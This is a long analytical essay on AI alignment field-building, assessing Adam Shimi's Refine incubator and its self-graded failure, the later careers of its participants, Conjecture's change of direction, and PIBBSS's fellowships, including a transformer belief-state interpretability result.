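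The history supports Shimi less firmly than he suggested. Optics before Newton also had many different approaches, yet it went without a shared theory for centuries. Choosing examples that end in a discovery also leaves out the fields where many attempts led nowhere. The electricians could see that their mistake was productive because they had a jar that stored charge. Alignment researchers need some equivalent to tell a productive mistake from an ordinary one.

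Shimi did not use the word "preparadigmatic" in explaining Refine, nor in his later account of its results. The idea is still there in his explanation of why so few people were developing new approaches. He saw three obstacles:

- Newcomers learned the field from established conceptual researchers and absorbed what he called their "ontological commitments", meaning their assumptions about what the problem consists of.
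- Newcomers and the people who trained them overestimated the entry requirements. Shimi thought that much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that nobody needed to know all the earlier literature or have a background in machine learning.
- People who started alone got almost no feedback. The Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers, and beginners usually knew nobody they could ask.

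His complaint about mentors relied on alignment lacking a paradigm. In Kuhn's normal science, inheriting a teacher's assumptions is an advantage because students can skip the arguments about fundamentals. It becomes a problem only if the teachers are probably wrong about the fundamentals, or if nobody can tell which of them is right.

### Twelve weeks with one mentor

Other programs for newcomers already existed, but Shimi thought their purposes differed from Refine's. SERI MATS matched newcomers with established researchers, which he called the "accelerated PhD" model. AI Safety Camp had recently moved toward the same model. AGI Safety Fundamentals was a course, and in his view its author's assumptions strongly influenced it. PIBBSS aimed for diversity, but not directly at producing new conceptual researchers. Refine would instead work like the start-up incubator Y Combinator and help participants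 develop their own ideas.

The first cohort ran from August to October 2022, initially in France for administrative reasons and then in Conjecture's London offices. Participants received travel, housing and a stipend, which Shimi had advertised as about $3,000 a month after tax. He selected them first for resourcefulness, then for access to "weird and different ideas and frames", and last for an understanding of alignment. He picked Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had extensive contact with the field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

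Before arriving, participants read posts by five researchers with different views of alignment: Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. They spent the first week on the history and philosophy of science, including productive mistakes and the case for pluralism, and the second on the epistemology of alignment, or how anyone can know things about the problem.

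For the remaining ten weeks they repeated a cycle. A participant developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked for its assumptions, its limits and anything interesting about how it failed. If they decided the idea was still open, the participant pursued the new directions the discussion had suggested. They closed an idea if they saw no clear way to improve or extend it, or if it was irrelevant or not a priority, and the participant wrote it up and started on something else. At the end, Shimi would help participants apply for grants or jobs.

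Shimi was the only mentor. He described the role as that of a generalist who could see the value and the problems in almost any approach. He hoped a generalist would pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist while still steering people toward the hard parts of the problem. The arrangement also saved the time of established conceptual researchers, who were scarce. But everyone in the cohort depended on one person's judgment about which mistakes were productive, whereas five specialists would probably not all have had the same biases.

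### Evaluation before and after, but not during

Shimi said openly that he wanted to protect participants from constant judgement. He quoted a long passage from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* about people whose work may show nothing for years and then succeed all at once, and who meanwhile look like failures to their relatives and peers. Shimi agreed that the anxiety of being permanently evaluated is harmful. But he also had to select people and eventually decide whether the program had worked.

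As a compromise, Shimi planned to evaluate candidates at selection and the program in a post-mortem, and to think only about how to help in between. This was partly in line with Anna Salamon's advice to relax evaluation, but he suspended it for only twelve weeks and said in advance that he would judge the program afterward. That is a much smaller departure from ordinary evaluation than MIRI's, which had no end date. Still, a mentor who puts off judging the program may notice its faults only after the cohort has gone home.

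He also arranged for five established alignment researchers from outside the program to judge the results. Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth each agreed to look at the output of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Shimi had named all of them except Kumar as examples of the kind of researcher he hoped Refine would produce. Excitement is a loose standard, but the work could still fail to meet it, and five judges with different agendas are a better test than one.

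Nobody seems to have published the five evaluators' judgements. *Refine*, Bloom's page collecting the Alignment Forum's posts about the program, lists fifteen posts, none of them a report by the evaluators. In his own account, Shimi wrote only that several unnamed alignment researchers had said that participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. This is encouraging about what the participants learned, but it doesn't show whether their research was exciting, which is what the evaluators had agreed to consider. Shimi added in a footnote that some participants had already been working in alignment, and that researchers had also given negative feedback. He gave more weight to the positive comments because the field is so negative in general. Praise from alignment researchers does carry more information if they criticise nearly everything, but people also tend to be kind when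 a program's organiser asks about his participants. Outsiders can't weigh these two tendencies without seeing the comments.

### No successes out of five

Shimi delivered the post-mortem on 24 November 2022 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). He stated the target as creating more conceptual alignment researchers "with their own radically different agendas", and then reported what had become of the five, without giving names:

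- Two were pursuing research bets of their own, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still building a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means work that helps other people enter the field.
- One felt a need to learn more before working directly on alignment.

"Based only on The Target above, this is 0/5", he wrote, and he concluded that the pilot had failed by its original measure. Few organisers of training programs grade themselves this severely in public. He could do so because the target was specific enough to tell whether the pilot had met it.

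The target had also become harder since Shimi invited applications. He had originally wanted each participant to finish with a research bet that deserved funding and about six months of further work. The two people pursuing their own bets may have met that standard, depending on whether anyone funded them. Another researcher later called it a bit harsh to count only genuinely new directions, because even a program that did everything right should expect very few of them and more variations on existing approaches. He also thought three months was clearly too short; Wentworth had needed about a year to win his first grant.

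The other results were better. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, roughly five each, and some excited Shimi. They became more productive and met many researchers. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

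Bloom's page includes eight of the participants' posts. Several are about learning the field or taking stock of it, such as Chin's *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* and his *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*. Others make proposals, such as Bricman's *Representational Tethers*, which suggests tying an AI's internal representations to human ones. On the copy of the page that shows readers' votes, the eight posts score between 12 and 23 points, while Shimi's account of the program's failure scores 51. Votes are a poor measure of research, but these don't suggest that the forum's readers were excited about a new agenda.

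Zero successes among five participants is weak evidence about how well a program of this kind could do. Suppose each participant independently has a probability *p* of developing a radically different agenda. The chance that all five fail is (1 − *p*)⁵, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.45, so at 95% confidence (one-sided) the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%. With a true rate of 10%, which would arguably be excellent for something this rare, a cohort of five would still produce no successes 59% of the time. At that rate, Shimi would have needed 29 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The calculation also treats the five as independent, but they shared a mentor and a curriculum. A flaw in either would have affected all of them, so the result is even weaker evidence than the formula implies.

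Refine also had no comparison group. Nobody followed the applicants whom Shimi turned down, or people with similar backgrounds who went to another program. The survey can't replace a comparison group, because it asked five people who had just spent three paid months together to guess what they would have done instead. A reader of Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* asked whether anyone had statistics on programs meant to produce conceptual researchers. Shimi knew of none, though he guessed that the organisers of MATS might have some. Without a base rate, even one clear success in the cohort would have been hard to interpret.

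### Shimi's explanation of the failure

Shimi blamed the result on a lack of optimisation, by which he meant that he had not designed each part of the program around the target. The problems began with recruitment, when he advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). The applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist among them. Recruiting from the field's existing communities was a serious flaw in a program for people with unusual frames.

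He had also not insisted strongly enough on four traits when selecting participants: wanting to start conceptual alignment work immediately, tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating their own ideas, and making mistakes and learning from them. Most participants did well on these traits, but everybody was weak on at least one.

Finally, he thought he had taught the wrong things. Discussion had centred on two of his own themes, epistemological vigilance and "unbounded atomic optimization" (his account of why alignment is hard). He wished he had given participants explicit exercises and a broad survey of current research, and had pushed them early on to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment. They did eventually understand the problem well, but he thought they could have done so sooner, which would have left him less work translating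 their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

These explanations are plausible, but two of them fit poorly with the original diagnosis. If newcomers lose their originality by absorbing existing views, a broad tour of current research could make them less original, though it may do less harm than a long apprenticeship in one view. The participants also spent much of their time on their mentor's own concepts, which a generalist mentor was supposed to prevent. Shimi later said that he had been providing only his "own idiosyncratic ideas".

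All of his explanations also assume the plan would have worked if he had executed it better. Refine leaves the same ambiguity that Soares admitted about MIRI's failed project. Better recruitment might have produced new agendas, or an incubator may be unable to produce them on demand because they depend on years of thought about a particular subject. Running a second cohort with different recruitment would have been the natural way to find out.

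### Was it the right target?

Shimi planned no second cohort. Running Refine properly would take more effort than he had given it, and he thought MATS was already doing well at training conceptual researchers. He had also come to doubt that producing people with new agendas was the right aim. He now considered the main difficulty to be working out concretely what would solve alignment and what kind of person could do it, and he thought that creating new researchers would "delegate" that work to the next generation. Delegating could make sense if there was plenty of time, because each generation of researchers would train a larger one, or if there was little time and he had no ideas of his own. But Shimi led Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how alignment research should proceed, and he thought this work was promising and completely neglected.

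His objection applies to any program meant to produce people who will find the right approach, because such a program can always leave the hard question to its graduates, who may leave it to the people they train. But his conclusion reverses his argument from July, that answers come from many partial attempts and not from one person who sees what matters. By November he preferred to work on what mattered himself. He may have been right about how best to use his own time, but his reasons were not evidence against making many partial attempts.

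In the comments, a reader doubted that MATS would replace Refine, because MATS matched newcomers with mentors, did not emphasise new agendas and recruited almost entirely from the same communities. Shimi answered that he had passed on some of his ideas to the MATS organisers, including the importance of productive mistakes and a basic reading list on the history of science. He agreed that MATS would probably not reach people with very different backgrounds, but thought PIBBSS might. He had created Refine partly because people outside America had no program to attend in person, and other organisers were now fixing that. A later retreat, AFFINE, took up another of Refine's aims by concentrating on "frame-finding" and the deep difficulties of alignment.

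### What the participants did later

Shimi gave his score within weeks of the program's end, so the participants' later work is a fairer test. Leake is the clearest candidate for a delayed success. In *Orthogonal*, she announced a European nonprofit of that name for agent foundations research and described herself as its founder and an LTFF-funded researcher. LessWrong's *Organization Updates* dates the announcement to 19 April 2023, about six months after Refine ended.

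Leake planned to write down a goal in formal mathematics that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it. Orthogonal explained that the next step was to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and acts on it. The group's best candidate for the goal was a proposal called QACI. The agenda was Leake's own, and few people were working on anything like it. But it belonged to an established tradition, since she classed the work as agent foundations and wrote that she largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk. It therefore probably doesn't count as radically different in Shimi's sense.

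Orthogonal also made itself hard to evaluate. Leake expected significant progress within "months to years", which is too vague to be a dated target. She thought unlisted posts, which readers can open only if they have the link, were a reasonable default for publishing to outsiders, because she worried that some results could help people build dangerous AI. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide to organisations he considered worth funding, Zvi (2025) said he had funded Orthogonal in the past and still recommended it as a long shot worth trying, but he reported that his sources were "not as enthusiastic as they once were".

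Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus, a research group that started in October 2023. According to a Timaeus progress update, its first priority was to support work on singular learning theory, an established mathematical theory of learning, and on developmental interpretability. The group wanted to test whether the theory's predictions held for realistic neural networks. This agenda has a better claim to novelty within alignment, and researchers could test it. Zvi called the group's work solid, saw evidence that it had influenced research at leading labs, and reported high praise from Hubinger, Wentworth and Kosoy, three of the people who had agreed to judge Refine's output.

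It is hard to credit Refine with that success. Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach at Timaeus. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had come through MATS with Hubinger as his supervisor, so a graduate of the apprenticeship model was leading the most promising new agenda connected with a Refine participant. Hubinger also advised Timaeus, which makes his praise less independent. Zvi's 2025 list of the group's leaders did not include Gietelink Oldenziel, who by then had helped announce ILIAD, a series of conferences on theoretical alignment. In March 2026, he and others announced an alignment journal. He has become an important organiser of theoretical research, which is valuable, but Refine was meant to produce researchers with new agendas.

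Linsefors is one of the leaders of AI Safety Camp, which Zvi recommended above the other training programs on his list. But the camp dates from 2017, as Linsefors has noted, well before Refine. Her more recent research is on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. She has written about how a network can run many small circuits at once using shared parts, and tested the mathematics by setting a network's weights by hand. She has also worked with colleagues on decomposing the parameters of a small language model. This research is easier to check than most of what Refine was meant to produce, and it extends an existing line of work. Bricman went on to Straumli, a venture that evaluates AI systems. Chin's later work is harder to trace, and he does not appear to have published an agenda of his own.

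These careers support Shimi's prediction that most participants would contribute to the field, but they don't clearly show that his score was wrong. Counting Orthogonal as a success would make the result one in five, which is compatible with true success rates from about 1% to about 66%, with each limit set at 95% confidence. Several of the five were already close to the field before Refine, so they might have done much the same without it.

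### Conjecture changes direction

Shimi had ended Refine partly to work on Conjecture's epistemology team, but the company was already changing direction. Its first research agenda had covered interpretability, conceptual alignment and epistemology. In November 2022, the month of Shimi's retrospective, it turned to *cognitive emulation*, an attempt to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in humanlike ways. Conjecture called this more modest goal "a far simpler and useful step towards a full alignment solution", in a summary that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Conjecture had supported Refine to find many approaches to alignment, but it now concentrated on one. By the middle of 2023 Shimi was working on other projects, and in December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for "cognitive software".

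In June 2023 outside critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They considered most of its public research low-quality and said it often lacked clear assumptions or adequate evidence. They accepted that exploratory work may begin as something like an opinion piece, but wanted researchers to eventually test their ideas theoretically or empirically. They also complained that outsiders could not judge whether Conjecture's plan for cognitive emulation was feasible, because Conjecture was withholding details for safety reasons.

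Most of this criticism concerned Conjecture's own staff and managers, and Refine's participants had been free to ignore the company's agenda. The criticism bears on Refine mainly because Conjecture supplied the mentor, and the critics thought Conjecture's leaders had too little research experience to guide others well. The critics did not assess the participants' posts, and they relied on Shimi's retrospective for whether Refine had met its goals.

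## 2022 to 2026: PIBBSS brings in researchers from other sciences

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021. Its main program is a three-month fellowship in which researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, ecology and law work on a project with somebody who already studies alignment. Refine, by contrast, recruited from the alignment field's own websites, and it ended with no radically new agenda. Adam Shimi helped write the announcement of the first PIBBSS fellowship before he started Refine, and the LTFF paid for both programs.

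### Aliens, animals and AI

The announcement began with *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which Arik Kershenbaum asks how anyone could study aliens without one to observe. He argues that natural selection constrains what an organism does far more than how it looks, because function depends less on the details of the environment. Using evidence from animals on Earth, a zoologist can therefore say more about how aliens would behave than about how they would look.

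Ammann and TJ thought alignment researchers were in a similar position, since they worry mostly about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Ammann called this the problem of epistemic access. But brains, ecosystems, languages, markets and legal institutions already exist, and they too adapt, pursue goals and withstand disturbance. *PIBBSS* (Ammann, 2022), a short LessWrong entry, described the aim as "facilitating knowledge transfer towards AI alignment" from the fields that study such systems. Ammann contrasted this with two other ways around the problem, experimenting on current machine learning systems and reasoning about idealised agents. All three require some assumption about what carries over to future AI. She assumed that intelligent behavior is a real phenomenon with its own regularities, which appear in whatever system produces it.

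Kershenbaum's argument is stronger than the one PIBBSS built on it. He relies on a single mechanism, natural selection, which he has good reason to expect wherever life evolves. AI comes from training and engineering, and it is not obvious which constraints on animals or markets also apply to AI systems, so each analogy needs its own argument. One of the sample projects in the announcement involves a long chain of inference. Ecologists have proposed that the tropics have so many species because so much energy flows through them, and animals in energy-poor places seem to be more versatile at finding food. The project was to find out whether this pattern is general, and then whether it helps predict when specialised AI services would beat a single general agent.

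The founders knew that shallow analogies were the main danger. Seeing where an analogy fails requires knowing both fields well, and few alignment researchers have time to learn a second science. PIBBSS therefore split the work between a fellow who knew the other science and a mentor who knew alignment. The mentors proposed the projects, so a project's expected value depended at first on whether an alignment researcher was excited enough to supervise it. This should weed out irrelevant ideas, but it also lets established researchers veto what newcomers study, an influence Shimi designed Refine to avoid.

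PIBBSS relied less on the claim that alignment lacks a paradigm than Shimi or Wentworth had. In its announcement, it based its case on missing observations, but a science can have a paradigm without direct access to its subject. Geologists broadly agree on how to study the Earth's core, though nobody has seen it. PIBBSS came closer to Kuhn's claim in 2024, when it wrote in a funding memo that AI development "is not grounded in a mature science" from which anyone could deduce that a system is safe. That September, Lucas Teixeira, by then its research director, adopted the phrase "non-paradigmatic" in a comment on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He took it to mean research that looks for new conceptual frames and is free of pressure to find short-term applications.

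The difference between the two complaints matters because a researcher who lacks concepts can reasonably go away and think for a long time, but one who lacks observations should find something to observe.

### The first twenty fellows

PIBBSS drew 121 applicants for the summer of 2022. The organisers set a trial task for about 60 of them, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. The largest group, about five, came from philosophy. About four came from physics and complex systems, about four from the brain sciences, and the rest from evolutionary biology, economics, chemistry and computational social science. Sixteen of the 20 had no earlier exposure to technical discussion of AI risk. The participants spent six weeks in a reading group before the program began, then worked on their projects with 14 mentors for twelve weeks, earning $3,000 a month.

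The organisers published their reflections afterward and were pleased overall. They judged that:

- six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising research;
- eleven to fifteen had gained significant exposure to alignment, and the program had made a real difference to twelve;
- three to five collaborations between fellows and mentors would last.

Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those said it had been better.

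Apart from the survey, these are the organisers' own judgments, and they did not define "interesting progress" beforehand. They had listed the benefits they hoped for, such as research insights and new people in the field, but set no numerical targets. This makes the result hard to compare with Refine's score of zero out of five.

Slightly more than half the projects concerned the theory of agents, complex systems or digital minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply insights from other sciences to modern machine learning had more trouble, and the ones that worked mostly had fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers said this was because a physicist or philosopher can discuss agency in familiar terms, but a biologist who wants to say something about deep learning must first develop concepts that connect the two fields.

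That is plausible, but some of the difference in success may also come from how easily the projects could fail. A twelve-week project on the general nature of agency seldom turns up facts that contradict it, while an analogy between evolution and deep learning can be tested against an actual neural network. The organisers wrote that the theoretical projects would help alignment mostly indirectly.

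The organisers' main regret was that too little of the progress led to anything others could read. A reader asked why they had not linked to the research they praised in their reflections. They replied that much of it was unpublished, because some fellows had submitted papers, others wanted to develop their ideas further, and a few projects had served mainly to inform a mentor. They also mentioned possible hazards in publishing. They offered to discuss a more detailed report with evaluators, within limits on what they could share.

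They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker. This is an odd criticism of a program that recruits academics, since papers go through peer review and most forum posts don't. Some of the papers also came out later, so a count of publications made in September 2022 would have missed them. In its memo, PIBBSS listed work by Sandbrink and colleagues on intrinsic motivation in learning, which started in the 2022 fellowship and appeared at CogSci, a cognitive science conference, in 2024.

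### What conceptual work should produce

While the first fellowship was ending, Ammann tried to say what conceptual alignment research is for. She published the proposal on one of Refine's blog-post days and credited many of the ideas to TJ. Instead of asking whether a piece of research solves alignment, she asked which of four "epistemic artefacts" it might yield:

| Artefact | What it contains | Examples she gave |
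|---|---|---|
| Map | A clearer understanding of something central to the problem, such as agency or values | Infra-Bayesianism, game theory |
| Risk scenario | A way that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the mechanism behind it | The paperclip maximiser, Critch's account of failures among many AIs |
| Target behavior | A description of what a safe and aligned system would do | Corrigibility, truthfulness |
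| Alignment proposal | A plan for building such a system | Iterated amplification, value learning |

Deconfusion, in MIRI's sense, belongs in the first row. Ammann compared the four to charting a territory, describing the monsters in it, choosing a destination and planning a route. She meant them to correct one another. A better concept of agency might change what researchers expect to go wrong, and a better account of what goes wrong might reveal a flaw in a proposal. Researchers who notice that a proposal fails may also have to revise the concept of agency it relied on.

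This suggests a stricter way to judge conceptual work than Soares's description of deconfusion did. If a new concept is supposed to be a map, somebody should eventually use it to find a risk or improve a plan, and a concept that does neither for years is probably a poor map. Ammann did not state this test, however, and gave no criterion for when a map is accurate or when its author should give up on it. Under this scheme, theorists could also keep improving one another's concepts, scenarios and proposals without testing any of them against outside evidence.

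Ammann also offered the scheme as reassurance for researchers who feel they are not "working on the real thing" because they have no complete plan. That may be kind and even correct, but it lowers the standard for an individual project. Her own list is a useful corrective, because it has many examples of maps and risk scenarios but not many of target behaviors or full proposals. By her account, the field in 2022 had far more work on describing the problem than on what a solution would look like.

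### From fellowships to longer support

After a second summer, PIBBSS began hiring people for longer. In *Become a PIBBSS Research Affiliate*, Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2023) offered $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to twelve, and expected to take on two to six people. Affiliates would pursue their own agendas and send PIBBSS a quarterly report on their progress and plans. They could succeed by publishing good results, founding a research group, making headway on a neglected idea or winning independent funding. The reports introduced a kind of regular evaluation that the fellowship lacked, but the program gave outsiders no comparable account.

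The same post lists a wide range of earlier work that PIBBSS had supported. Some people drew on army ants to study groups of interacting AI systems. One project used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to test Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis claims that many different minds will converge on the same high-level concepts, and Wentworth later developed it through the mathematics of natural latents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, studied whether tort law could make AI companies liable for the risk of catastrophe, which hardly resembles conceptual alignment research as Refine understood it.

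In her reply to Kidd, Ammann wrote that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". She had seen many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling but never led to anything useful, because their authors got no feedback that forced them to turn abstract notions into something that could be tested or built. She thought researchers who work only on theory are poorly placed to know what to do next or whether they are making progress. PIBBSS would still support ambitious theory from other sciences, but it now wanted that theory to make predictions about a real system.

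She called this bridging the theory-practice gap. Wentworth expected to cross the gap after a good deal of theory, but she wanted contact with real systems early enough to steer the theory. She also adapted a scale that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. Her version ran from vague ideas to agendas with some evidence behind them, and she wanted PIBBSS to move ideas from levels 1 to 3 up to levels 5 to 7. After that, the ideas could attract other funders on their own merits. This is closer to a target than anything PIBBSS had set in 2022, though deciding which level an idea has reached still takes judgment.

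Ammann left the leadership of PIBBSS in mid-2024 for the Safeguarded AI programme at a British government research agency, and became president of the PIBBSS board. Teixeira took over research, and Nešić took over operations. PIBBSS took on some of Refine's people as well as its interest in variety. Teixeira had earlier helped run Refine at Conjecture, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Refine's five participants, joined the PIBBSS board.

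Teixeira went further than Ammann and preferred quick feedback from present-day deep learning to what he called the "philosophy → math → engineering" approach of deconfusion and agent foundations. Adam Scholl questioned this in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He agreed that most work that founded a paradigm had involved some empirical feedback, but said it often looked nothing like normal scientific practice at the time. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon depending on "immediate feedback loops with present day" systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them.

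Teixeira said it would. He rejected only the idea that researchers must do long bouts of philosophy before any empirical work, and he thought Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from the industry of their day. History supports him on that point, since Carnot wrote about steam engines and Shannon worked for a telephone company. But Scholl's objection to the word "immediate" still holds. Darwin collected evidence for more than twenty years before publishing his theory, and a program that reviews people after six months might well have stopped supporting him.

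### A fractal inside a transformer

The best test of the new approach was already under way. In April 2024 Adam Shai, a neuroscientist and PIBBSS affiliate, posted an experiment he had carried out with Paul Riechers, a physicist, and other colleagues. They took a theory of prediction from physics, worked out what a trained neural network should contain if the theory applied to it, and then checked a trained network for it. The resulting paper is *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

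The theory is computational mechanics, which describes the structure an observer needs to predict a process as well as possible. Suppose a machine has states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. Such a machine is called a hidden Markov process. The observer knows how the machine works but not which state it is in, so the best the observer can do is assign a probability to each state and revise the probabilities after every symbol. This set of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

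Write *b*(*s*) for the probability that the machine is in state *s*, and *T*ₓ(*s*, *s*′) for the probability that a machine in state *s* emits the symbol *x* and moves to *s*′. After the observer sees *x*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

*b*′(*s*′) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *T*ₓ(*s*, *s*′) / *P*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the total probability of seeing *x*, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A simple machine shows how this works. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts with no idea where the machine is in its cycle gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the next digit is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer now believes with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random digit,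 so the observer knows exactly where the machine is.

The same machine shows why a belief state contains more than a forecast of the next symbol. An observer with no information expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and so does an observer who knows that the random digit comes next. But the second observer also knows that the digit after that will be a 0.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, is trained only to predict the next symbol. Shai and his colleagues argued that it should track the whole belief state to keep predicting well, because two histories can imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. They also expected the network to preserve the geometry of the beliefs, storing similar ones close together.

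They trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every state in Mess3 can emit every symbol, so the observer never becomes certain. Each new symbol moves the belief to another point, and after ten symbols there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. The researchers could calculate the belief for each history from the process alone. Together, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

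This is a real prediction because once someone has chosen the process, the mathematics determines the shape, and nobody can adjust it afterward to fit what the network contains. The shape is also strange enough that a researcher would be unlikely to find it by accident.

To look for it, the team used the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position in its input and that each layer reads and adds to. In this network the list had 64 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear probe, an ordinary linear regression that predicts each coordinate of the calculated belief as a weighted sum of those 64 numbers plus a constant. The probe recovered the fractal from the trained network. The match was poor early in training and improved as training went on, so the probe was not producing the shape by itself. The probe also had only 65 adjustable numbers for each coordinate,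 which gave it little freedom to fit tens of thousands of histories.

Mess3 is limited as a test because each of its hidden states favours a different symbol. Every belief about the hidden states therefore goes with a different forecast, and a network that represented only the next symbol might look much the same as one that represented the beliefs. The team therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Many different beliefs about this process lead to the same forecast. The network still represented these beliefs differently, although the information was spread over several layers and the last layer did not hold all of it. This result is better evidence than Mess3 that transformers represent more than the next symbol.

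The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper that year. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Riechers, Shai and Daniel Filan studied how a transformer could carry out the updates, since Bayes' rule works through the symbols one at a time but a transformer's attention layers process all earlier positions together. They found that early layers hold a constrained approximation to the correct beliefs, and they could predict its shape. Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai extended the work to recurrent networks the same year. Because the teams overlap, these extensions add less confidence than an independent replication would.

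The result is still several steps away from a method for making AI safe. Nobody knows the hidden process behind human language, so researchers can't calculate the right belief states for a large language model and check them in the same way. A linear probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In its memo, PIBBSS criticised mainstream interpretability researchers for doing too little to disprove their own interpretations. Shai's experiments do well by that standard, because the theory predicted a specific shape and could have been wrong. A stronger test would change a stored belief and check whether the network's predictions change to match.

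### How much credit PIBBSS deserves

The result fits the approach PIBBSS adopted in 2024 better than it fits the program's founding argument. Ammann and TJ wanted to learn about future AI from systems in nature, but Shai and his colleagues tested a general theory from physics directly on an artificial network, without any analogy to a brain, an ecosystem or a market. Bringing in people from other sciences clearly mattered, but the experiment doesn't show that animals or institutions are good stand-ins for advanced AI.

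PIBBSS did help the team. Teixeira co-wrote the paper, and the memo credits the organisation with improving the quality and speed of the experiments. Gietelink Oldenziel, another co-author, had helped bring Riechers into the field. But Ammann acknowledged that the team's ideas were already fairly mature compared with others PIBBSS might support. Shai was also an affiliate with more than a decade of research behind him, so his success is weak evidence of what the summer fellowship does for people who arrive without a plan.

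It was also far from typical. By 2024 PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows and had six affiliates, and the best of that many projects will be impressive. Other researchers noticed this one. Among the posts listed under Ammann's LessWrong entry, Shai's has 426 votes, against 115 for the next highest, and he went on to found Simplex, an organisation that continues the research. The rest of the output has had less attention, though several pieces passed some form of review. A paper from the 2023 fellowship on how agents learn social norms appeared at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and a study of lying in language models appeared at a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference.

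According to the announcement, a few fruitful agendas would make up for many failures. As with the LTFF's grants, outsiders can check this only if they learn about the failures, but PIBBSS has mostly published summaries of its cohorts and lists of its successes.

### Who can judge blue-sky research?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought PIBBSS mostly supported "blue sky" research that was unlikely to succeed but could be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. About half of the technical research at MATS was applied, and he thought MATS had the better portfolio overall. But AI companies and MATS already supported that kind of work, so he wanted someone to fund the research they left out.

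Kidd also hoped PIBBSS would develop "connectors", his term for people who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start new paradigms. He thought developing them ideally took 12 to 24 months. MATS was poorly suited to this because it ran for ten weeks and chose people based on its mentors' preferences. The PIBBSS fellowship is barely longer and also relies on mentors, so by this argument the affiliate program deserved most of the support.

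His evidence was PIBBSS's record of recruiting experienced academics, and he singled out Shai, Weil and Martín Soto, who worked on decision theory. But he wrote that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, which PIBBSS seemed well placed to provide. This is circular, because a funder is trusting the organisation he is funding to judge its own field. He tried to reduce this circularity by urging PIBBSS to publish how it chose applicants and research priorities, and to ask for criticism.

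Clem, who had led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that this was important and said PIBBSS did not do it very well. He also wanted to involve academics outside AI safety, and complained that no venue was mainly for this kind of basic research. Nešić then explained that board members, alumni, mentors and others who knew PIBBSS read the applications, set research tasks and held interviews before matching fellows with mentors. PIBBSS chose affiliates mostly on recommendations and research records. Both procedures favour the judgment of people already close to the organisation, as references to the LTFF did in 2021.

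Kidd worried most that PIBBSS would drift into mainstream interpretability and stop being a home for "weird ideas". A recent mentor who worked on interpretability answered that his own field was "pre-paradigmatic" and needed people with different backgrounds. He suggested that empirical work should make up 10 to 20 percent of the program, half of it interpretability. Ammann favoured 10 to 15 percent and feared that PIBBSS would lose something essential above 20. Interpretability researchers can run an experiment in an afternoon, so a field that lacks a paradigm, as the mentor thought his did, can still test its ideas.

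Another commenter doubted that worst-case research would ever be used. He expected AI companies to rely on easier methods that work only if AI improves gradually, even if better theory existed, because those methods are much less trouble. Kidd replied that the speed of improvement mattered less to his decision than other things, such as how long it would take to build general AI. He added that theory could still prove useful if progress stalled, or if people needed to oversee alignment research done by AI. The commenter found the point about oversight the most persuasive. The exchange was only about when good theory would be valuable, so it doesn't help anyone tell good theory from bad.

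### New name, larger grants

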